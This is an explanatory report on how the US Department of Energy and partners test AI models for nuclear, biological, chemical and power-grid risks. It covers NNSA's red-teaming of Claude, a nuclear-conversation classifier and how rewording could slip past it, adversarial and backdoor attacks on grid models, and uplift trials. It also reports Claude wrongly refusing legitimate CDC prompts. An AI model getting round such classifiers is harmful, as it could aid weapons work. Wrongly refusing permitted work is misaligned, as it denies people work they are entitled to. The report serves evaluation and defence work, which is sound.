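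Good test questions can be secret too, because they focus on the steps that are difficult for weapons programmes. A list of them would show a foreign government where to direct its effort.

A chatbot's correct answer about nuclear weapon design may be classified, even if the model worked it out from public sources. Under the Atomic Energy Act, such information is restricted data unless the government has declassified it, no matter who produced it. Lawyers call this information "born secret". Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

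If a chatbot produced real nuclear weapons information, its developer's servers would hold a document that the company might have no right to keep, and its staff might not recognise the document as secret. The better the company's own red team was at drawing out such information, the more legal trouble it could cause. Anthropic puts it more mildly, describing the evaluation as "challenging for a private company acting alone".

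### Claude in a top-secret cloud

The testing began about six months after Biden signed the 2023 order and six months before NSM-25 called for a permanent testing system. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA started with Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle of the three sizes Anthropic then sold. It later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had unveiled in June 2024. Judging by these dates, customers were already using both models when NNSA tested them, so the results could improve later safeguards but could not delay either model's release.

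Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company, and NNSA worked with the model in a top-secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in such an environment. Inside the secure system, experts with clearances can ask classified questions, check the answers against classified facts and store the model's output, while Anthropic's staff stay outside.

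The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an arrangement of this kind, in which Claude runs on Pentagon systems. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, once Anthropic has supplied the model, it cannot see the questions, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software but has to train a replacement.

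NNSA's pilot was earlier, so its details may have differed, but a frozen model would suit a red team well because the experts could come back weeks later with a better question and know they were testing the same system. But the results go out of date when the model is replaced, because the new one may behave quite differently.

Neither NNSA nor Anthropic told Axios how many experts or questions were involved, or what would have counted as a failure. Wendin Smith, who ran NNSA's counterterrorism and counterproliferation work, described the purpose as testing AI's ability to "generate outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". This closely matches the wording of section 4.1(b), so NNSA apparently saw the pilot as a way of carrying out the order.

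Anthropic did not disclose the findings, although it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. NNSA would have had reason to keep even a reassuring result secret, because revealing that Claude had failed on a particular subject would show which subjects the experts consider important. Anthropic kept selling its models, but this is weak evidence that it heard nothing it found alarming, since no rule obliged it to act on NNSA's advice.

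The pilot was due to run through February 2025, the month after Trump took office and revoked the 2023 order. Axios thought it unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of president, but the nuclear testing continued for at least seven months after the revocation. Anthropic later wrote that the two sides began working on safeguards after a year of red-teaming, which would be about April 2025, and that the evaluations were still going on in August.

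### Did NNSA test other companies' models?

NNSA probably tested models other than Claude, although Claude appears to be the only one anyone has named. As Fu told the Senate, NNSA was testing both open and proprietary models by September 2024. It could have tested the open ones without telling their developers.

Anthropic seems to have been the first developer of proprietary models to cooperate with testing at the top-secret level. If the company was right that no frontier model had been in a top-secret environment before, NNSA ran any earlier tests of rival models at a lower classification, with a narrower range of questions. OpenAI said that a comprehensive nuclear evaluation of o1 would require working with DOE, which also suggests that the department had not yet done one.

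Other developers later signed testing agreements with the government, but these agreements do not show that NNSA's weapons experts have put questions to the developers' models.

### From a list of indicators to a classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. This one labels conversations about nuclear weapons as concerning or benign, and Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter. Building it required NNSA to share some of what its red team had learned without revealing secrets.

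NNSA first drew on the red-teaming to compile a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a possible attempt to develop a nuclear weapon from a discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then used the list to build a classifier that could label conversations in real time.

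To check the classifier, NNSA and Anthropic needed conversations whose correct labels they already knew. NNSA could not share classified questions, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they used invented, or synthetic, prompts. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate the rest. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 prompts.

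Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked that the scores matched the expected labels. The company adjusted the classifier in response to their comments and repeated the process. It then started using the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

This was a good solution because NNSA gave the company only a screened list of warning signs, some example prompts and verdicts on invented conversations. But the screening also limits the classifier, which has no direct way to look for any warning sign that NNSA considered too secret to list.

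The test was also somewhat circular, because the classifier and the prompts both came from NNSA's guidance. A high score shows mainly that the classifier follows the guidance, not that the guidance covers everything a real bomb-maker might ask. Anthropic's account is unclear about whether the final figures come from new prompts or from ones the company had already used to refine the system. If the prompts were reused, the figures probably overstate the classifier's performance slightly.

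### What the percentages imply

Anthropic reported that, in preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms on benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* points out that the classifier therefore passed 5.2% of the harmful prompts as benign.

Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmful, but this report estimates the number from the percentages. There were no false alarms, so every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These errors made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful. A set of 300 would include about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 benign ones.

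The classifier raised no false alarms on 80 benign conversations, which is a good result from a small sample. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3.7% would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80 conversations (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05), so by the usual 95% standard, the test cannot rule out a rate of nearly 4%. The detection rate is more certain because it was measured on more prompts, and by the same standard the true figure is probably between 91% and 97%.

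A false-alarm rate of nearly 4% may sound harmless, but it would swamp the real cases if those are very rare. Imagine 100,000 benign conversations about nuclear subjects and 10 harmful ones. These numbers are invented, since Anthropic has not published the real ones. The classifier should catch nine or ten of the harmful conversations, and the number of false alarms depends on the rate that the test could not pin down:

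| True false-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 3,700 | About 1 in 390 |
| 1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 110 |
| 0.1% | 100 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 10 | About 1 in 2 |

All four rates are consistent with the published test. At the rate in the bottom row, a small team could read every flagged conversation, but at the rate in the top row, it would read hundreds of students' questions about reactors for each conversation that mattered. Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 benign prompts without wrongly flagging any to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate was below 0.1%.

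The table covers only conversations about nuclear subjects. Most people use Claude for other things, and the classifier is unlikely to mistake those conversations for weapons questions. But in a service with many users, even a tiny error rate would produce a lot of false alarms.

The 96% figure, which Anthropic put near the top of its announcement, is the least informative of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts, nearly three quarters of which were harmful. In the invented example above, a classifier that never flagged anything would be useless but still right 99.99% of the time.

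If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of getting past the classifier, a user who made ten attempts would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who finds a wording that works can reuse it. But the same user would probably also set off several alarms. The classifier is therefore better suited to finding suspicious users than to stopping every dangerous answer.

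### The classifier on real conversations

Anthropic thought the lack of false alarms suggested that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. In real traffic, however, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. Anthropic does not give the number of false alarms or the share of flagged conversations that turned out to be harmless, so readers cannot tell from its announcement which row of the table is closest to the truth.

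The company caught these mistakes with a second tool, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews many flagged conversations together. The wider context showed that people were discussing current events. Using two stages is a sensible way to detect rare events, because the first can raise too many alarms as long as the second removes most of the false ones with little effort. But the second stage can also make mistakes, and Anthropic published no error rate for the combination.

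Anthropic cites an accidental test as evidence that the classifier catches harmful content. Its red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying requests, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than the results on synthetic prompts because the red-teamers did not write their requests with the classifier in mind. But the red-teamers are not weapons scientists or terrorists, and Anthropic does not report in its announcement that the classifier has caught either.

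False alarms matter even when the only harm is a refused answer. According to the court's order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. The order does not connect those refusals with the nuclear classifier, but a reactor engineer could face similar ones. The weapons laboratories are an extreme case, since a Livermore scientist's legitimate questions might look exactly like the ones the classifier is meant to catch.

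Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. Wider adoption would help with chatbots that companies run on their own servers, but it would do little about open models, because someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the classifier.

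### The case against the classifier

In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a WIRED article, Gault (2025) asked whether the effort would work. One of the sceptics was Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute's summary, she considers Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier has nothing to protect.

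Khlaaf's argument also affects how to interpret the red-teaming. If NNSA's experts spent a year questioning Claude and got nothing dangerous out of it, its safeguards might be strong, or the model might just know too little to be dangerous. In the second case, the safeguards would remain largely untested.

Phillips showed that someone who has seen no secrets can produce a bomb design that the government wants to classify. A large language model has been trained on far more public physics and engineering than any undergraduate has read, and it may be able to combine that material into a design. But nobody built Phillips's bomb, and a would-be bomb-maker also needs nuclear material, which is very hard to get and a chatbot cannot supply.

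In October 2024, in a passage that Princeton CITP quotes, Anthropic recalled its earlier warning that frontier models might pose real CBRN risks within two to three years, and judged that those risks were now substantially closer. If that is right, it makes sense to build the classifier as a precaution before a model can do serious harm, although this does not show that the classifier has prevented anything yet.

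The classifier might also be useful even if Khlaaf is right about the training data. It looks for signs of what a user is trying to do, so it could identify someone who wants to build a weapon even when Claude's answers are worthless. Its value then depends on how well Anthropic responds to the users it flags, and the company has published little about that.

Khlaaf's objection is stronger against Anthropic's publicity than against NNSA's testing. Only testing by people with classified knowledge can determine whether a model can assemble something dangerous from public sources. NNSA's experts may already have determined this for the models of 2024. While their findings remain secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier was meant to address a danger the experts had seen or one they thought might come later.

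### The order to stop using Anthropic's technology

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The cause was a dispute over a military contract, unrelated to NNSA's tests. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

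Trump's post made no exception for safety testing. It gave agencies "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Pentagon, six months to phase out Anthropic's products, but it was unclear whether this covered DOE. A red team has to use a model to test it, so the order, read literally, would have stopped the government from checking Claude for nuclear risks while the public went on using it.

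An NNSA spokesperson said publicly in March that DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Government records in the court case show that NNSA also told its teams to "pause work" that it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists both steps among the agencies' responses in the days after Trump's post.

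The order also disrupted ordinary research. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* found that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, and at Lawrence Berkeley. On 2 March, *Can your lab still use Claude* (Buntz, 2026) reported that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude without risking their government work.

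The effect on the nuclear testing is harder to establish, because the court's account does not identify the contracts that NNSA stopped. The agency's instruction was broad enough to cover both red-teaming and further work on the classifier. Part of the work may already have finished, since Anthropic lists the classifier among its "past projects" with the department on a page about the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme for using AI in science. The page apparently predates the dispute, because in it the company looks forward to expanding its arrangements with DOE.

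Anthropic did not need the government's permission to keep using the classifier, which runs on the company's own service, and Trump's post did not require the company to turn it off. But Anthropic stood to lose NNSA's help in keeping it up to date. The list of indicators will need revising because new models may give more detailed answers than the ones the red team studied, and users may find new ways of asking.

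### The court cases

Anthropic sued the Pentagon and other agencies on 9 March, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), which DOE has posted on its website, barred the agencies from enforcing Trump's directive or anything they had done in response to it, which would include NNSA's pause. Lin delayed the order's effect by seven days and told the government to report by 6 April on how it was complying. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

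The injunction restored the situation as it was before 27 February, but it left agencies free to take any lawful action they could have taken on that date. Lin made clear that the Pentagon could still lawfully switch to another supplier. By the same logic, NNSA could no longer refuse to test Claude because of the president's post, but it could still decide for its own reasons that it did not need to, since the testing had always been voluntary on both sides.

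On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had penalized it without first giving it a fair chance to respond. She spared agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures, but DOE was not among them. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, lists DOE among eight agencies outside the Pentagon whose final orders to stop using Anthropic's products Lin ruled against. NNSA had called its step a pause, but the court evidently considered DOE's action more than temporary. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that Lin also barred the administration from enforcing the measures.

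In the other case, Anthropic went to court in Washington to challenge the Pentagon's use of a second legal power to designate it a supply chain risk. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in Defense Department work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

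This second ruling concerns the Pentagon, and NNSA belongs to DOE, so the ruling should not prevent NNSA from testing Claude with its own money. It could still cause difficulties at the laboratories, because they also do some work for the military and would have to keep Claude out of those projects.

### Where the nuclear testing stands in late 2026

No court ruling or presidential order now appears to stop NNSA from testing Claude, but neither NNSA nor Anthropic seems to have announced that the red-teaming has resumed. They disclosed little about it in 2024, so it may have restarted quietly or ended before the dispute began.

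Other parts of the government resumed testing Anthropic's models on classified systems. In June 2026, an unnamed official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in highly secure government computers. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that the model found some within hours, although this does not mean that it could exploit them that quickly. The exercise tested the government's computers, not Claude's knowledge of weapons, but it shows that classified work with Anthropic was still possible while the litigation over the dispute continued.

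NNSA also has more suitable computing than it did in 2024. On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for secret and restricted data, set up with Amazon Web Services, which had helped prepare Claude for the original pilot. NNSA presented the cloud as part of its digital modernisation, but it could probably also host a model for testing if a developer agreed to supply one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is the most recent Claude model that the department or Anthropic has publicly named as tested for nuclear risk. Two years later, Anthropic was releasing Fable 5, a limited version of the more capable Mythos.

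## What was built to test for biological and chemical hazards?

The best-documented biological test from a DOE laboratory involved ten Los Alamos employees, a common bacterium and ChatGPT. Los Alamos planned the work with OpenAI in 2024 and published the results in December 2025. No DOE laboratory appears to have published a test of AI models for chemical hazards. The government did help to build one public chemistry test, DualChem, which the company Scale AI and the Commerce Department released in October 2026.

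### The partnership between Los Alamos and OpenAI

Los Alamos and OpenAI announced their partnership on 10 July 2024, 16 days before the deadline for DOE's testing plan. OpenAI (2024) said the 2023 order had tasked DOE's laboratories with helping to evaluate frontier models, including their biological capabilities. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) also presented the work as support for the order, and said it had set up an AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group. The laboratory paid for the study from its own research budget.

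The plan was to watch people carry out standard laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, which could respond to speech and images. Participants could point a camera at unfamiliar equipment and ask what it was. The possible tasks included putting foreign genetic material into an organism, keeping cells alive and separating them in a centrifuge. These tasks are routine and safe, but making a biological weapon requires similar skills, so they can stand in for hazardous work. OpenAI planned to test both experts and novices, while Los Alamos mentioned only experts when it described the experiment.

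Earlier tests had used only text. According to Los Alamos, GPT-4 had given people "mild uplift" in finding information that could lead to a biological threat.

### Why a test score is weak evidence of uplift

Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what a person could do without it. To measure it, researchers usually give one group the model and a similar group only the internet, then compare the results. If 45% of the first group and 30% of the second complete a task, the uplift is 15 percentage points. If both groups do equally well, there is no measurable uplift, however good the model's answers were. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends the same comparison for dangerous capabilities in general, to measure how much risk a model adds beyond the tools someone already has.

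A benchmark, or standard set of questions for a model, has no such comparison and usually no human user. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that biology benchmarks mostly test facts and short tasks on a screen. They leave out manual skill and do not show whether a beginner would ask the right questions or could use the answers. OpenAI similarly noted that writing down the steps for mass spectrometry, a way of identifying molecules by their mass, is much easier than performing them correctly with real samples.

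Benchmarks are far cheaper than laboratory trials, and researchers can rerun them on every new model, but they become less informative over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer reveal much about what newer models can do. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks.

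### What Los Alamos found

The published experiment was narrower than the plan. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited no experts, only ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology. They randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Over three days, each volunteer tried to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Anyone who failed could try once more.

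| Result | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one at the first attempt | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Passed all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mass spectrometry confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group did better on every measure, but the numbers are too small to establish uplift. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, random assignment would put at least three of the four first-attempt successes in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, so some people in either group may have finished only with expert help. The task was probably too easy as well, since most of the internet-only group eventually completed it, which left little room for ChatGPT to improve the success rate.

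Los Alamos had dropped the voice and video features after early trials because volunteers found them distracting and the model kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-only o1 seemed to solve this, although some users complained that its long answers slowed them down. These observations may be more useful than the scores. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a model could refuse to give instructions for operating common biological equipment, although this would also inconvenience many students. A question-and-answer test would be unlikely to lead to the idea for such a guardrail.

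In its July 2025 summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research*, Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The paper, which came five months later, more cautiously describes the results as consistent with uplift, which is the most a study of ten people can support, and calls for more participants.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical significance, because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record exactly where people go wrong and how the model changes that. They propose a few large trials, perhaps run by a consortium, whose findings researchers could turn into cheaper benchmarks for later models. This is a sensible way to decide what to test, but an agency that wants to know whether a model is dangerous also needs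 some idea of how large the effect is, which detailed notes on a few volunteers cannot provide.

Other work at the laboratories is harder to find. OpenAI lists an October 2024 Los Alamos report on o1-preview, its first reasoning model, but does not give the report's subject. Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest do not appear to have published anything like the Los Alamos trial, though they may have done classified work.

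### A larger trial outside the department

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, ran a trial big enough to test for a large effect. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half the participants could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off.

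Only nine people completed the three core tasks: four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from a cut of about three quarters in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold increase. This rules out a very large benefit but not a moderate one, and there were some signs of a moderate benefit. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the completion rate was higher in the AI group.

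The chat records help explain why AI did not help participants more. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for a task that involved assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Computer-based tests gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed an internet-only group, and even experts, on computer-based biology tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group. The comparison with the laboratory study is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks. Still, an agency with only the computer-based result would probably have overestimated how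 much the models of 2025 helped beginners in a laboratory.

It could also understate the risk. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for hands-on skill as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. They believe that models can put into words much of what makes such a project succeed. His case doesn't show how often others would succeed, and it involved explosives rather than viruses. But volunteers who turn up for four-hour sessions may be a poor guide to what someone that persistent could do.

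Neither laboratory trial tested people with real training, who may gain more from AI. The review suggests that users with some university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better than novices. The expert group OpenAI had planned for Los Alamos would have helped test this. Both trials also used models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

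### What Johns Hopkins advised

In late 2024, DOE asked for advice on a proposed AI initiative called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology. Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024), in *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science*, replied for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on 11 November. They wanted DOE to concentrate on capabilities that could cause a pandemic, and proposed four steps:

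1. Define the hazardous capabilities, with help from scientists and policy experts.
2. Set measurable risk thresholds before testing, and decide what to do if a model crosses them.
3. Run repeatable tests before release, such as red-teaming, automated benchmarks and controlled uplift trials.
4. Match the response to the risk, from screening customers or restricting access to a model's weights up to halting development.

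Section 4.1(b) set no pass mark, and the thresholds would have supplied one. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for an agency to explain away a bad result. But applying a threshold for uplift would require a large, expensive trial. It would need roughly 300 people in each group, about 60 times as many as Los Alamos had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30%. Few developers would delay a release for that. Los Alamos set no threshold, and its paper appeared about a year after OpenAI released o1.

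The pilot did follow another part of the advice, which was to use safe substitutes and never test a pandemic-level capability in a laboratory. Hanke and colleagues suggested, for instance, checking whether an AI-designed change makes a harmless microbe spread more easily. They were thinking of specialised models trained on biological data such as DNA and protein sequences, but the Los Alamos trial tested only a chatbot. The main worry about a chatbot is that it could pass existing expert knowledge to an amateur, whereas a specialised model might design something that no expert has made. Hanke and colleagues also wanted models tested in combination with each other and with automated laboratories.

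They advised DOE to keep dangerous outputs and test questions secret. Even a general finding that a model can help with bioweapons might attract people who would misuse it, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to look harmless. But they also thought companies needed more information, so they recommended regular meetings between government and industry, possibly with classified briefings. They also recommended security clearances for some company staff, which would have made it easier to warn a developer about a classified result.

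### DualChem

Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, signed a research agreement with AISI, the Commerce Department's centre, in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presented the first benchmark from that agreement on 28 October 2026. By then AISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government had chosen chemistry as the subject (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

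DualChem has 600 questions written by chemistry experts, most of whom hold advanced degrees. The questions are dual-use, meaning the same answer could serve legitimate research or help someone do harm. Scale keeps them out of public circulation so models cannot learn the answers in training. Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly.

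Scale also measured uplift and found that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks by themselves and about 48% with an AI model. This is a substantial gain for partly trained users, whom the laboratory trials left out. But the gain was in answering questions, and the biology trials are a reason not to assume that it would carry over to laboratory work.

The models often recognised that a question was dual-use and usually answered it anyway. This is not necessarily a failure, because the benchmark's questions have legitimate uses and a model that refused every dual-use question would be useless to chemistry students. It is more worrying that refusals had little to do with the danger. Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings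 of each case's seriousness also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. Making a model refuse more often would not be enough to fix these problems.

The 2024 agreement had given Commerce the lead on unclassified chemical testing, so it is not surprising that DualChem came from Commerce and a company. Chemistry also suits an outside contractor better than nuclear weapons do, because many chemists without security clearances can write good questions. DOE's laboratories may have contributed, since Sehwag credits unnamed government experts with helping to set the benchmark's scope. The agreement also left DOE free to run its own unclassified chemical tests, but more than two years later the department does not appear to have published any.

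## What was built to protect the power grid and other critical infrastructure?

In April 2026, DOE launched Mjölnir, a testbed on which energy companies can attack their own AI models and measure how well the models withstand the attacks. It is the clearest public example of a DOE testbed for models rather than chips, but it addresses only one of two questions that the 2023 order combined.

Section 4.1(b) called for tests of whether AI could produce outputs that may represent a threat to critical infrastructure or energy security. Instructions for shutting down a substation, a site that changes the voltage of electricity on its way to customers, would clearly qualify. A wrong forecast from a model that a utility uses to decide how many power stations to run would arguably qualify too. These dangers need different tests, because the first arises when an attacker uses a capable model and the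 second when a utility relies on an unreliable one, in which case a more capable model might well be safer.

DOE is responsible for energy, one of the 16 sectors the government counts as critical infrastructure, so its published work on infrastructure deals mostly with electricity. Much of that work comes from the Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER).

### The April 2024 assessment

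A separate part of the order told the agencies responsible for each sector to assess the risks of using AI in that sector. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that AI could give operators better tools for detecting cyberattacks but would also expose them to new ones.

DOE (2024) released a summary of its assessment for energy on 29 April 2024, six months after Biden signed the order. The department expected AI to make energy systems more secure, reliable and resilient, and it sorted the risks into four categories:

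| Risk | Illustrative example |
|---|---|
| Unintentional failure | A model meets a heatwave worse than any in its training data and underestimates demand |
| Adversarial attack on the AI | Someone alters sensor readings so that a model misses a fault |
| Hostile use of AI | An attacker uses a language model to find a way into a control system |
| Compromise of the software supply chain | A utility installs an AI tool that contains malicious code |

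Hostile use is the only category that concerns a model helping an attacker. The others, including supply-chain risk, concern AI that the energy industry itself relies on. A real example of supply-chain risk soon followed. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* mentions a near miss at OpenAI in April 2026, after attackers infected a popular open-source software library.

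The assessment surveyed possible dangers. It did not measure how likely any particular model was to cause them, which would require a testbed.

### The grid testbed of 2023

In December 2023, Fu told Congress that DOE's national laboratories were already developing AI to detect and counter cyberattacks on local electricity networks. The work included a software environment for red-teaming and a "hardware-in-the-loop" testbed, which connects real equipment to a simulated grid so researchers can stage an attack without cutting off anyone's electricity.

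Fu did not name the project, but the description closely matches Mitigation via Analytics for Grid-Inverter Cybersecurity, which Lawrence Berkeley leads and CESER sponsors. Inverters convert the current from solar panels or batteries into the form the grid uses, and an attacker who controlled enough of them could disrupt a local network. *Security of Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR, formerly NREL), lists Siemens, Cornell Tech and the research arm of a national association of rural electricity cooperatives as partners. NLR and Cornell Tech are working out how to red-team the AI that detects the attacks, because a detector that an attacker can fool gives the operator false confidence.

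The 2023 order did not start this project. NREL's *Security of Artificial Intelligence*, an older version of the same account, traces the money to a fiscal year 2023 research call under the infrastructure law. That fiscal year ended a month before Biden signed the order. In February 2026, NLR still described testing and demonstration on the hardware as a future second phase.

### How Mjölnir works

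Mjölnir evaluates models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. A user uploads a model and runs a set of adversarial tests on it. According to DOE's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly, behave unsafely or expose sensitive data, and how it performs after a failure or compromise. Users can compare several models on the same scale and see which is most robust "and by what margin".

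DOE does not name the attacks, but two well-known kinds would fit its description. In an evasion attack, an attacker makes small changes to a model's inputs to cause a large error in its output. In an extraction attack, an attacker queries a model repeatedly to recover private information from its training data, such as a factory's electricity use. Planted training data of the kind Gleason described would be harder to detect, because the uploaded model may behave normally until it receives an input that only the attacker knows.

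The February 2026 paper *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* illustrates what an evasion test can find. Grid operators need to calculate how electricity will flow through their networks, and a neural network can approximate the answer quickly. The researchers searched systematically for inputs that would make a state-of-the-art model of this kind go wrong, and found some. Their test grid had only 14 connection points, and they kept customers' demand fixed. They expect that varying demand as well would produce worse errors. A utility that tried a few typical inputs could easily miss such errors, which is a good argument for a shared facility whose staff know how to look for them.

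DOE intends Mjölnir for utilities, grid operators, technology vendors, national laboratories and research institutions. It has not published any scores or named any organisation that has used the testbed, and there does not appear to be a technical paper. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the attacks are realistic, or whether a model that does well on Mjölnir would withstand a skilled attacker. Some utilities may have no model to upload, because they buy forecasts from a vendor that keeps the model. They would have to persuade the vendor to run the tests and share the results.

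### An example: choosing between two forecasting models

Suppose a utility whose customers typically need 1,000 megawatts (MW) is choosing between two models that forecast demand. It tests both against an attacker who can change temperature readings by up to 1°C. The figures below are invented, and Mjölnir's real measures may differ.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on a normal day | 2.0% (20 MW) | 2.4% (24 MW) |
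| Average error under attack | 9.0% (90 MW) | 3.5% (35 MW) |
| Attacker's success in guessing whether a customer's data is in the training set (chance is 50%) | 52% | 65% |

Without the adversarial tests, the utility would choose Model A. Even with them, A has the smaller average error over a year unless attacks occur on more than about 25 days. If *p* is the share of days with an attack, the average error is 2.0 + 7.0*p* per cent for A and 2.4 + 1.1*p* per cent for B. The two are equal when *p* is 0.068.

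But the average is a poor guide when one bad day can cause a blackout. If the utility keeps 50 MW of generation in reserve, it can cover a typical shortfall from B under attack, but not one from A. The utility might therefore prefer B, although B reveals more about customers. It could ask the developer to retrain B on neighbourhood totals instead of individual records, then repeat all the tests to see whether the change made the forecasts worse.

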